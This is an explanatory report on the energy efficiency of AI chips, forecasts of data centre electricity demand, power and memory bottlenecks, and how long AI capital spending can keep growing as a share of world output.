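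Whether it makes sense to run chips more slowly to save energy depends on whether power is scarce. Electricity is only about a tenth of the yearly cost of an AI data centre. If a slower setting cut power by 20% and output by 10%, the owner would save 2% of the yearly cost but lose 10% of the output, which is not worthwhile if power is plentiful. But if the grid connection limits the site's power, the owner could install 25% more chips on the same power and get 12.5% more output.

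This trade-off also affects the CMOS limit. The middle of the voltage range that Ho and colleagues used is about 0.25 V, where transistors are much slower than at today's 0.7 V. A data centre would need more chips at that voltage to do the same work, so the chips would need to be cheap as well as efficient. If voltage never fell below 0.6 V and the other quantities took their middle values, the limit would be a little over a quarter as high.

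### Technologies outside the estimate

Ho and colleagues excluded several kinds of computer that might exceed their limit. None has a visible share of the market yet, and every chip in Epoch AI's sales table is a conventional digital processor.

**Reversible computing** avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing information. Its logic gates produce enough output to reconstruct their inputs. A Toffoli gate, for instance, has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original values. The circuits must also recover the energy stored in their wires, which today's chips turn into heat. They can do this through adiabatic switching, which charges and discharges each wire gradually. Switching ten times more slowly wastes roughly a tenth as much energy, but it also slows the computation.

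Reversible programs also need more memory, because a computer that cannot erase its intermediate results has to store them or undo the steps that produced them. Demaine and colleagues note that any computation can be made reversible, but the early general methods need either exponentially more time or memory that grows with the square of what the original program used. Erasing the extra memory later only postpones the energy loss. They found better compromises for particular problems. In a network of a thousand points, one method of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points can cut the number of bits erased by a factor of about a thousand, while increasing memory by at most a constant factor. This saving would hardly matter on today's chips, where the Landauer minimum is a tiny part of the energy used.

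Some adiabatic techniques have been used commercially for years. AMD's processors from late 2012 recycled energy in the circuit that distributes the clock signal. Demaine and colleagues report that this reduced total energy use by 24%. In a small demonstration in 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovered part of the energy in its logic circuits. Nobody yet sells a reversible processor for AI.

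**Analogue and in-memory computing** are often combined. An analogue chip represents numbers as voltages or currents instead of strings of bits, so it can add many numbers by joining wires. An in-memory chip calculates where the data are stored, which avoids the large amount of energy used to move data between memory and processor. But analogue signals are noisy, and converting them to and from digital form can use up much of the energy saved. EnCharge AI announced an analogue in-memory chip in 2025, but for laptops and workstations rather than large data centres.

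Makers of conventional chips are adopting a milder version of the same idea by moving memory closer to the processor. AMD has stacked chips vertically since its MI300X, and Ibarra and colleagues expect Nvidia's next architecture, Feynman, to do something similar. These designs shorten the wires without giving up digital logic, so they are probably more likely to produce gains over the next few years.

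**Optical computing** uses light, which can carry data over long distances with little loss. Optical links between racks are already standard, and manufacturers are bringing them closer to the chip. One version of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch has 32 optical units in the same package as the switch chip, though Chu and colleagues expect the version with separate optical modules to be more common. Calculating with light is less advanced. In 2025 Lightmatter described a processor that performed about 65 trillion operations per second at roughly 16-bit precision on 80 W, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule, which is less than an H100 achieves.

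### Energy per operation and energy per task

The CMOS limit applies to single operations, but users care about results, such as an answered question or a working program. Shankar distinguishes energy per bit, per instruction and per application. A better algorithm can reduce energy per application on the same chip by completing the task in fewer operations.

Early tests of Rubin show how far the measures can diverge. Ibarra and colleagues compared how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces, Rubin and Blackwell systems could generate each second per megawatt. They used results from CoreWeave for Rubin and their own July 2026 benchmarks for GB300, a later version of Blackwell. Rubin generated nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200. Its advantage was larger at 200 because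 fast responses depend heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast.

Software also affects efficiency. Rubin's advantage reached tenfold at 150 tokens per second when compared with Blackwell's results from 2025. Much of that came from the older software on the Blackwell system, so the tenfold figure includes a year of software improvements as well as the gain from new chips.

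Prices give a rough idea of how quickly the combined gains arrive. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of this came from competition between AI companies rather than better hardware and algorithms, so energy per task has probably fallen more slowly than the price. Still, the price fell much faster than a 40% yearly gain in operations per joule could explain. Every task requires some minimum number of operations, but nobody knows that minimum for work such as writing software, and it can't be inferred from the CMOS limit.

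## What share of the world's electricity does computing use, and what do forecasts assume?

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA (2026). That is about 1.7% of the world's electricity and 0.3% of its total energy supply. The agency's central forecast, the Base Case, is about 950 TWh in 2030, or roughly 3% of the world's electricity.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers in the United States alone will complete 183 GW of data centres by 2032. At full load, these would use about 1,600 TWh a year, far more than the IEA forecasts for data centres worldwide in 2030. Much of the gap disappears when both figures refer to the same year and to average power. The rest depends on how many projects developers finish on time. The main obstacles are getting grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, rather than a worldwide shortage of energy.

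### What do the figures include?

According to the IEA, data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused sites, which have large numbers of servers containing AI chips, grew by 50%. World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows use by conventional sites rising by about 40% over the same period. These figures imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 140 to 155 TWh in 2025, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

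That is somewhat more than the 75 to 125 TWh estimated from AI chip sales. The definitions differ, and the IEA may also assume that the chips run closer to full load.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* counts everything inside a data centre, including servers, storage, network equipment, cooling and backup power. It excludes phones, personal computers, the networks that carry data between buildings, and the factories that make the chips, so the 1.7% is a minimum for computing as a whole. Naik guessed in 2014 that all computing used 1,000 TWh a year, when data centres used about 200 TWh. If the other 800 TWh has not changed, computing now uses about 1,300 TWh, or 4.5% of the world's electricity. Because Naik's figure was a rough guess, the true share could easily be a percentage point or two higher or lower.

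### How does the IEA make its forecast?

The calculation starts from equipment:

1. The IEA takes industry forecasts of how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next five years.
2. It estimates how much power the stock of servers draws on average, given how efficient and how busy they are.
3. It adds storage, network equipment, cooling and other needs of the building.

Servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity. Cooling uses about 7% at an efficient site run by a large cloud company and over 30% in some companies' server rooms. The Environmental Law Institute's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) shows that the equipment and operating data in the IEA's first model came from the market research firm IDC. The 2026 update uses shipment forecasts from another firm, Omdia.

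The forecast depends most on shipments of AI chips. In the IEA's Base Case, the number shipped each year rises 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when manufacturers add around 20 GW of AI servers, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's sales table implies that they added about 10 GW in 2025 (6.4 GW of chips, multiplied by 1.53 to include the rest of the server). The Base Case therefore implies that yearly additions will roughly double in five years.

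By these numbers, AI servers would draw roughly half of their maximum power on average. If additions rise steadily from 10 to 20 GW a year, the world will have 85 to 90 GW of AI servers by the middle of 2030, not counting retirements. The 465 TWh a year for AI-focused sites averages 53 GW, or about 44 GW without cooling and losses.

Starting from shipments avoids the need to predict how people will use AI. Published figures for ordinary queries are too small to explain the forecast. Google puts the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gives 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use only 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' present consumption.

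Other uses need far more electricity. By the agency's indicative estimate for an openly available model, an AI agent that reasons through a task in several steps can use around 50 watt-hours in the chips alone. Ten billion such tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year. The forecast therefore assumes that companies will find enough demanding work for the servers they buy. If they do not, they will leave servers idle or stop ordering them, and electricity use will fall short of the forecast.

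### The outlook to 2035

The IEA published four cases in 2025 and kept the same framework in 2026:

| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | People adopt AI slowly, and local obstacles delay construction | about 700 TWh | under 2% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as the Base Case, with better software, chips and buildings | about 970 TWh | 2.6% |
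| Base | Present trends, with limits on energy and chip supply | about 1,200 TWh | about 3% |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption and fewer supply problems | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |

In the IEA's Base Case, data centres' electricity use grows by 14% a year until 2030 and then by less than 5% a year. If growth continued at 14%, data centres would use almost 1,900 TWh in 2035, more than in the Lift-Off Case. Industry forecasts of server shipments cover only about five years, so less evidence supports the slowdown after 2030 than the earlier growth. The IEA warns that use could exceed its forecast after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

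In the 2025 version of Lift-Off, the agency's highest case, data centres' electricity use triples by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The 2026 update moves Lift-Off closer to the Base Case for the years before 2030 because shortages of equipment and grid connections have worsened.

### Why do forecasts for the United States differ?

The United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. The report, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, starts from server shipments, as the IEA's work does. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, starts from construction projects instead. Its report *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) gives a range of roughly 380 to 790 TWh for 2030. The IEA's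 US figures below come from *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton), which compares the three methods.

| Forecast | Starting point | 2024 | 2030 | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 version | Server shipments | 183 TWh | 426 TWh | – |
| Smith and colleagues | Server shipments | 192 TWh | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 11.8% (9.5% to 15.3%) |
| EPRI | Construction projects | 177 to 192 TWh | 380 to 790 TWh | 9% to 17% |

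The estimates for 2024 agree closely, but the forecasts differ on growth. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between their forecast and the IEA's to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips. Their data are newer but may be too high for the United States. IDC gives only a world total for custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs, and the main forecast assigns all of these chips to US data centres, although Google also runs TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

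Smith and colleagues also do not account for changes in the availability of grid power, while the IEA allows for bottlenecks. If power is scarce, manufacturers may still ship the servers, but data centres will not be able to switch them all on.

The forecast depends as much on assumptions about how the servers run as on how many there are. The main forecast assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, that servers training models run at 80% of their computing capability, and that servers answering users' requests run at 20%. Raising both 20% figures to 30% increases the forecast to 782 TWh with the same number of chips. Cutting chip shipments by 15% lowers it to 578 TWh, and shortening the chips' working life from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh.

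If Smith and colleagues' forecast for the United States and the IEA's forecast for the rest of the world are both right, data centres will use about 1,170 TWh in 2030. That is almost a quarter more than in the IEA's Base Case, but still only about 3.5% of the world's electricity.

EPRI's range depends on how many projects developers complete. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the assumptions for 2030:

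- **Low:** developers finish most sites now under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. Data centres use 9% of US electricity.
- **Medium:** they finish all sites under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The share is 13%.
- **High:** they finish everything under construction or in advanced planning, and 30% of projects in early planning. The share is 17%.

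EPRI's range is about 60% higher than its previous one, from 2024, mainly because developers have since announced so many projects. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues exclude, so the overlap between the two forecasts is weaker evidence for either than it appears.

### Can the pipeline be reconciled with the forecasts?

Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW measures power at the end of 2032, while the IEA and EPRI forecast energy use during 2030. The table converts the 183 GW into energy use in 2030, on the assumption that developers complete it at a steady pace from the start of 2025 and have 126 GW in service by the middle of 2030.

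| Calculation | Capacity | Yearly electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pipeline at full load, end of 2032 | 183 GW | 1,600 TWh |
| Part in service in mid-2030, at full load | 126 GW | 1,100 TWh |
| The same part at 50% to 75% average load | 126 GW | 550 to 830 TWh |
| The same, with a quarter of it cancelled or late | 94 GW | 410 to 620 TWh |

The load factors come from two sources. Smith and colleagues estimate that sites use around 50% of their grid connection on average, because they need spare capacity for reliability and maintenance. The IEA cites EPRI measurements of 75% at large cloud companies' sites and 57% at smaller sites whose owners rent out space. New sites start well below these averages because operators install servers over several years.

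Van Nieuwerburgh writes that the build-out would "double the electricity consumption of the entire U.S. residential sector". American homes use roughly 1,500 TWh a year, so the comparison holds only if the new sites run at nearly full load.

The pipeline consists of new sites, so the last row is comparable to growth in consumption. Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, which is within the range of 410 to 620 TWh. Their forecast implies that sites will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, with growth of 22% a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the total to about 220 GW, 175 GW more than in 2024. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW, so the pipeline and Berkeley Lab's forecast could reflect the same construction boom.

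The IEA forecasts that US data centre consumption will grow by around 240 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which requires only 37 to 55 GW of new capacity at the same average loads. For this forecast to hold, developers would have to cancel or delay more than half of the 126 GW in the pipeline.

The two estimates may count different projects. At the start of 2026, the IEA found that completing every planned project would at least double the world's commercial data centre capacity, which was then about 80 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh's US total is more than twice that increase, and it excludes another 118 GW due after 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is more recent, which may explain part of the difference, since announcements grew quickly during 2026. It probably also includes more early-stage projects.

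### A shortage of energy or of connections?

The Base Case adds about 93 TWh of data centre demand each year. World electricity use grew by around 800 TWh in 2025, so power companies would have to build only slightly faster to supply it. The IEA expects data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of growth in world electricity demand up to 2030. Based on Smith and colleagues' figures, the share in the United States is about a third.

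Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the states and cities where they cluster, at 20% to 30% according to the IEA. In Virginia they use more than 25%, and EPRI expects between about 40% and 60% by 2030. Worldwide, developers plan to put over half of new capacity in existing clusters. The largest AI sites have more freedom to choose a location, but they also tend to be near cities. Of the 21 that the IEA examined in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

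A data centre needs a connection that can carry its maximum load, and the local grid needs enough power stations and lines to meet demand at the busiest hour. Building these takes longer than building the data centre:

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 3 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |

Requests to connect to the grid overstate future demand. In Texas, large users had asked to connect 63 GW by December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres, and over 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* warns that requested capacity alone is not a reliable guide to future demand, since developers abandon some projects and build others in stages. The requests still cause delays, because the grid operator has to study what each one would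 require. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers requested 16 GW for data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

Some projects can avoid the worst delays. Grid operators can connect a site sooner if its owner agrees to cut demand or use batteries when power is scarce. AI companies can also split a large training run between sites. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which includes forecasts by Epoch AI, predicts that the largest runs will each need more than 4 GW by 2030, up from 100 to 150 MW in 2025. It reports that companies have already coordinated training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Sites that close together may still depend on the same regional grid, so companies would have to spread them further apart to get the full benefit.

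Local opposition is another obstacle, and faster grid construction would not remove it. According to figures the IEA cites, it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

### Can data centres generate their own power?

Many US developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by building gas power stations on site. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites the research firm Cleanview's finding that a third of planned US data centres would have their own power supply, mostly from gas.

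Few of these power stations have been built. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 of them, totaling 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, 10% was in site preparation, 11% had visible buildings, and about 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier. Estimates of the total pipeline vary. The agency's April report gives more than 100 GW worldwide, while Kauf's slides from June show 47 GW in the United States.

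On-site power also requires spare generators. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes without it each year, but a gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. If a 1 GW site had ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, all ten would be available at once only 60% of the time. With fifteen turbines, the site would be short of power for about half an hour a year if the turbines failed independently, and batteries or backup generators could cover some of that. The IEA estimates that a site needs 30% to 70% more turbine capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW site.

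Spare turbines do not protect a site if its gas pipeline fails. They also respond too slowly for some AI work, so owners need batteries as well. At one training site, demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, whereas a typical small turbine takes about five minutes to start.

All this equipment makes on-site power expensive. The agency estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines are available 85% of the time, compared with as little as $60 for grid power in Texas or Louisiana. Even with more reliable turbines, on-site power costs more than large industrial users pay for grid power in much of the United States.

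Turbines are scarce too. Orders rose by 70% in 2025. US buyers ordered about 54 GW, just over 40% of the market, which implies a world total of roughly 130 GW. That is more than twice the 50 to 60 GW leading manufacturers can make in a year. Data centres did not cause most of this surge. Only around 10% of the US orders were for turbines to power them directly, though utilities ordered others partly to meet data centre demand.

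The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. Some of this would be spare turbines, so it would supply 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity, far less than the one-third share of projects that Cleanview found.

### Does power limit the growth of AI?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a constraint than most people think, because AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. Electricity is about a tenth of the yearly cost of an AI data centre.

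Delay costs data center owners much more than expensive electricity does. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of revenue, opening one month earlier would bring in enough to cover a doubling of the electricity price for more than two years. Owners therefore have good reason to buy expensive turbines, batteries or fuel cells if these let them start sooner.

An early example of on-site generation is a large AI site in Tennessee, which began with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then used them less once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of battery storage. The IEA examined 21 other large sites and found that their combined capacity tripled in 18 months, to more than 6 GW.

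The IEA nevertheless concludes that bottlenecks make the fastest near-term growth less likely. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI considers what a buyer can afford, while the IEA considers how much equipment the industry can deliver. A company that pays more can get a turbine sooner, but if factories are already at full capacity, another customer waits longer. High prices increase total supply only when manufacturers expand, and the largest are doing so cautiously after years of weak orders. GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly output to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030.

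AI companies could still outbid other customers for turbines. If they bought half the turbines the leading manufacturers can make, they would get 25 to 30 GW a year, enough for 15 to 23 GW of data centres after the overbuild. Smith and colleagues forecast that US data centres will need an average of 17.4 GW of new connections a year. Epoch AI's position is therefore plausible for AI companies, but utilities and other countries would have to wait for their own power stations.

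The rapid growth in 2025 is weak evidence about the next few years. Grid connections take so long that sites that opened that year probably secured their power before the present queues formed, so growth could slow even if AI companies remain willing to pay.

Chips may be scarcer than power in the meantime. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory per chip in 2023, and the IEA expects more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to open, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

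Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Epoch AI's growth figures imply that 2026 sales will add 30 to 43 GW of demand including networks and cooling, or about 19 to 27 GW for the servers alone, which suggests that sales are already near this limit. If so, building more power stations would not let companies install many more AI chips in 2027, though better grid connections would help them use the chips they have already bought.

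Memory supply cannot explain the later years of the Base Case, however. The IEA expects additions of only around 20 GW a year by 2030, which is below the ceiling that memory supply sets today, and the new memory factories should be open by then. Additions would stay that low only if power and construction limited them, or if companies wanted fewer servers than recent growth suggests.

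## What share of economic output goes into computing, and how long can it rise?

The United States spent about 1.5% of its GDP on computing infrastructure in early 2026, compared with 0.7% between 2015 and 2022, according to Epoch AI. Worldwide, capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of gross world product.

These shares are still modest, but the large cloud companies have been raising their capex by about 70% a year. At that rate, AI spending would rise from 1% to 10% of GWP in a little over four years if GWP stayed constant, or just under five if it grew by 5% a year. Spending cannot keep growing that fast for long, though computing capacity could still grow after the share stopped rising.

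### How do analysts measure the share?

Epoch AI adds up three kinds of US investment: computers and related equipment, data centre construction, and networking equipment. Figures for the first two come from official statistics. To separate AI from ordinary office computers, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP to the present and attributes any spending above it to AI. The rise from 0.7% to 1.5% of GDP equals about $250 billion a year in an economy of roughly $31 trillion.

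Official statistics don't separate data centre networking equipment from telephone and broadcasting equipment, so Epoch AI estimates networking from the accounts of Arista, a maker of network switches. Arista earns 91% of its switch revenue from data centres and has 19% of the world market for Ethernet data centre switches. Dividing its data centre revenue by 19% gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of this, or $25 billion, to the United States, then adds Nvidia's separate InfiniBand switches. Networking is therefore about 0.1% of GDP, so even a large error in the estimate would barely change the total.

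The trend for ordinary computers matters more. The method understates AI spending if companies have postponed buying office computers to pay for AI, and overstates it if they are buying more office computers than the trend predicts. Epoch AI found that spending on computers since mid-2023 has closely followed both imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to US customers, which suggests that the error is still small. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), warns that such estimates may become less reliable as other changes since 2023 affect computer purchases.

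Company accounts are more up to date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, or about 2.3% of US GDP, well above Epoch AI's figure of 1.5%.

Timing and geography explain most of the gap. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures imply that the four companies spent only about $130 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of 1.7% of GDP. If 70% of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for networking, their US spending was 1.2% of GDP. Other companies and ordinary computers can account for the rest of the 1.5%. The share has probably risen since. If the AI part grew as fast as the four companies' capex, the US total was close to 2% of GDP by the third quarter.

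Epoch AI describes $1 trillion in worldwide AI spending as almost 1% of gross world product and 3% of US GDP. The share of gross world product is 0.8% if we use the IMF's 2026 projection of $126.3 trillion. The 3% figure compares the whole world's spending with one country's GDP, so it does not mean that the United States spends 3% of its output on AI.

### Why do published shares differ?

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts US technology investment at about 4% of GDP in 2025. That figure covers all information-processing equipment and software, which includes much more than AI. Companies invest about three times as much in software as in computer hardware.

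Cloud companies' capex also includes assets unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since Amazon also owns warehouses and delivery centres. But that share reflects many years of purchases, and Amazon intended the "vast majority" of its 2025 capex for AI and data centres, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. However, when a cloud company rents a data centre, the owner pays for the building, so the cloud company's purchases of property and equipment understate the total cost of the build-out.

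Buying imported computing hardware does not directly raise US GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a US company buys a $35,000 server assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $35,000, and GDP does not change. Most AI chips come from factories in Asia, and the servers often come from Mexico or Vietnam.

Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that technology investment added more than one percentage point to the annual rate of US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Over the first nine months, it contributed about 20% of GDP growth after the same adjustment. The economist Jason Furman had calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of the year. The two results are compatible because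 foreign factories met much of the extra demand.

Official statistics probably also miss some of the spending by the five largest data centre builders, according to Klein's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* (2025). One possible reason, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, is that statisticians classify some AI servers as supplies used up in production, which GDP excludes, rather than as long-lived equipment.

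Investment before subtracting imports is the better measure for testing whether spending can continue, because the buyer has to pay for a server wherever it was made. Using the world total avoids this choice, since one country's imports are another's exports.

A third approach measures what the AI industry produces. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada puts US "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025. This figure is close to the increase in infrastructure spending mostly by coincidence. AI GDP measures value added, which includes what companies earn from machines they already have, while investment is what they spend on new ones.

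Adding up sales of AI services would give yet another share, because GDP includes a consumer's chatbot subscription directly but includes a carmaker's subscription only as part of the price of its cars.

| Measure | Yearly amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World AI capex, 2026 (Epoch AI) | about $1 trillion | 0.8% of GWP |
| Capex of four US companies, 2026 (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 0.6% of GWP, or 2.3% of US GDP |
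| US computing infrastructure, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | about $470 billion | 1.5% of US GDP |
| US technology investment including software, 2025 (Carpinelli and colleagues) | about $1.2 trillion | 4% of US GDP |
| US AI value added, 2025 (Import AI) | about $250 billion | 0.8% of US GDP |

### Is the AI build-out larger than past investment booms?

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The 183 GW that he expects developers to complete in that period would cost $7.5 trillion, at $41 billion per gigawatt. Most of the remaining $2.8 trillion would go to sites that open later.

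The average implies much higher spending than today's. The five largest cloud companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, or about 1.3% and 2.5% of US GDP. If those shares approximate spending on the whole US build-out in those two years, the other six years would have to average about 4.2%. The projection already excludes 227 GW of projects that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers never to complete, or 43% of the total he considered, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*.

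Van Nieuwerburgh finds that spending at 3.63% of GDP would be larger relative to the economy than the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. In the September version, railways averaged 2.24% of GDP between 1870 and 1890, and telecommunications 1.10% between 1996 and 2003. The March draft gave 1.1% for electrification between 1905 and 1925 and 1.6% for highways between 1956 and 1973. It put telecommunications at 0.8%, so the historical estimates can change by more than a third between drafts.

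The railway comparison is weaker than it looks. In an October interview reported by EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said that the historical figures were not all calculated the same way, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips and servers, which are the equivalent of the trains and account for 68% of the cost of a campus. Without them, the AI build-out would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway share.

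Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway tracks. A railway company could stop investing and still run trains on the same line for decades, but a data centre owner has to replace most of the equipment after about five years. A given share of GDP spent on computing therefore leaves less infrastructure that lasts than the same share did in the railway boom.

The comparison still shows that an economy can devote 2% or more of its output to one technology for 20 years. It does not establish that a 3.63% share is impossible or that investors would earn a return on it.

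### How long could spending keep growing by 70% a year?

If capex and GWP both grow at steady rates, the time needed to reach a given share is

years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth factor of capex ÷ growth factor of GWP)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For capex growing by 70% a year and GWP by 5%, including inflation, the second part is ln(1.70 ÷ 1.05) = 0.48. A tenfold rise in the share then takes 2.30 ÷ 0.48 = 4.8 years. The table applies the formula to other growth rates, always starting from 1% of GWP.

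| Yearly growth of AI capex | Years to 3% of GWP | Years to 10% | Years to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 50 | 69 |
| 20% | 8 | 17 | 24 |
| 40% | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The last column is close to an absolute limit. Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of GWP, so AI spending at 25% of GWP would use all of it unless people consumed less.

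Capex growth would limit other spending much earlier. If capex started at 1% of GWP and grew by 70% a year, its growth would take up 14% of the increase in world output in the first year, about 60% in the fourth and about 96% in the fifth. All other spending combined would then barely grow, and after inflation it would buy less than the year before.

At 70% growth, starting from a share of 0.8% instead of 1% would delay each date by less than six months. The growth rate matters far more. At 20% a year, the share would take 17 years to reach 10%, and at 10% a year it would take half a century.

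Spending has recently grown by more than 70% a year, but forecasters expect growth to slow. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capex at nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion. The 2027 total would be a little over 1.1% of GWP, which the world economy could still afford. TrendForce had previously forecast only 50% growth for 2027. Since forecasts a year ahead are uncertain, they are weak evidence that growth will slow.

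### What happens when the leading AI companies run out of spare chips?

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that growth in the leading AI companies' computing capacity will soon depend more closely on total spending. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI grew faster than the world's stock by taking a larger share of the chips that companies were already buying.

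Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Because their share cannot exceed 100%, they cannot outgrow the total indefinitely, and they would have to slow down sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded as quickly.

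After that, the leading companies can quadruple their capacity each year only if the whole stock quadruples, which means annual additions must quadruple too. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1, a year. In 2025, new capacity grew 2.7-fold while cloud companies' capex grew 1.7-fold, so each dollar of capex bought about 1.6 times as much capacity as the year before. If capacity per dollar kept improving at that rate, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Both results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that capex would have to more than double annually.

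If AI capex grew 2.5-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $16 trillion in 2030, or 10% of GWP. At 3.1-fold a year, it would reach 19%. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, the leading companies will have to expand more slowly, probably within a few years.

Epoch AI's timetable depends on a few years of data and uncertain estimates of who uses which chips. OpenAI's plans imply a slight slowdown. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before. More efficient chips would make its computing capacity grow faster than its power capacity.

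### Can the companies raise enough money?

Spending can also stall because companies run out of money, even if the world economy could afford much more. Large cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capex was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh also expected this to happen for the first time in 2026.

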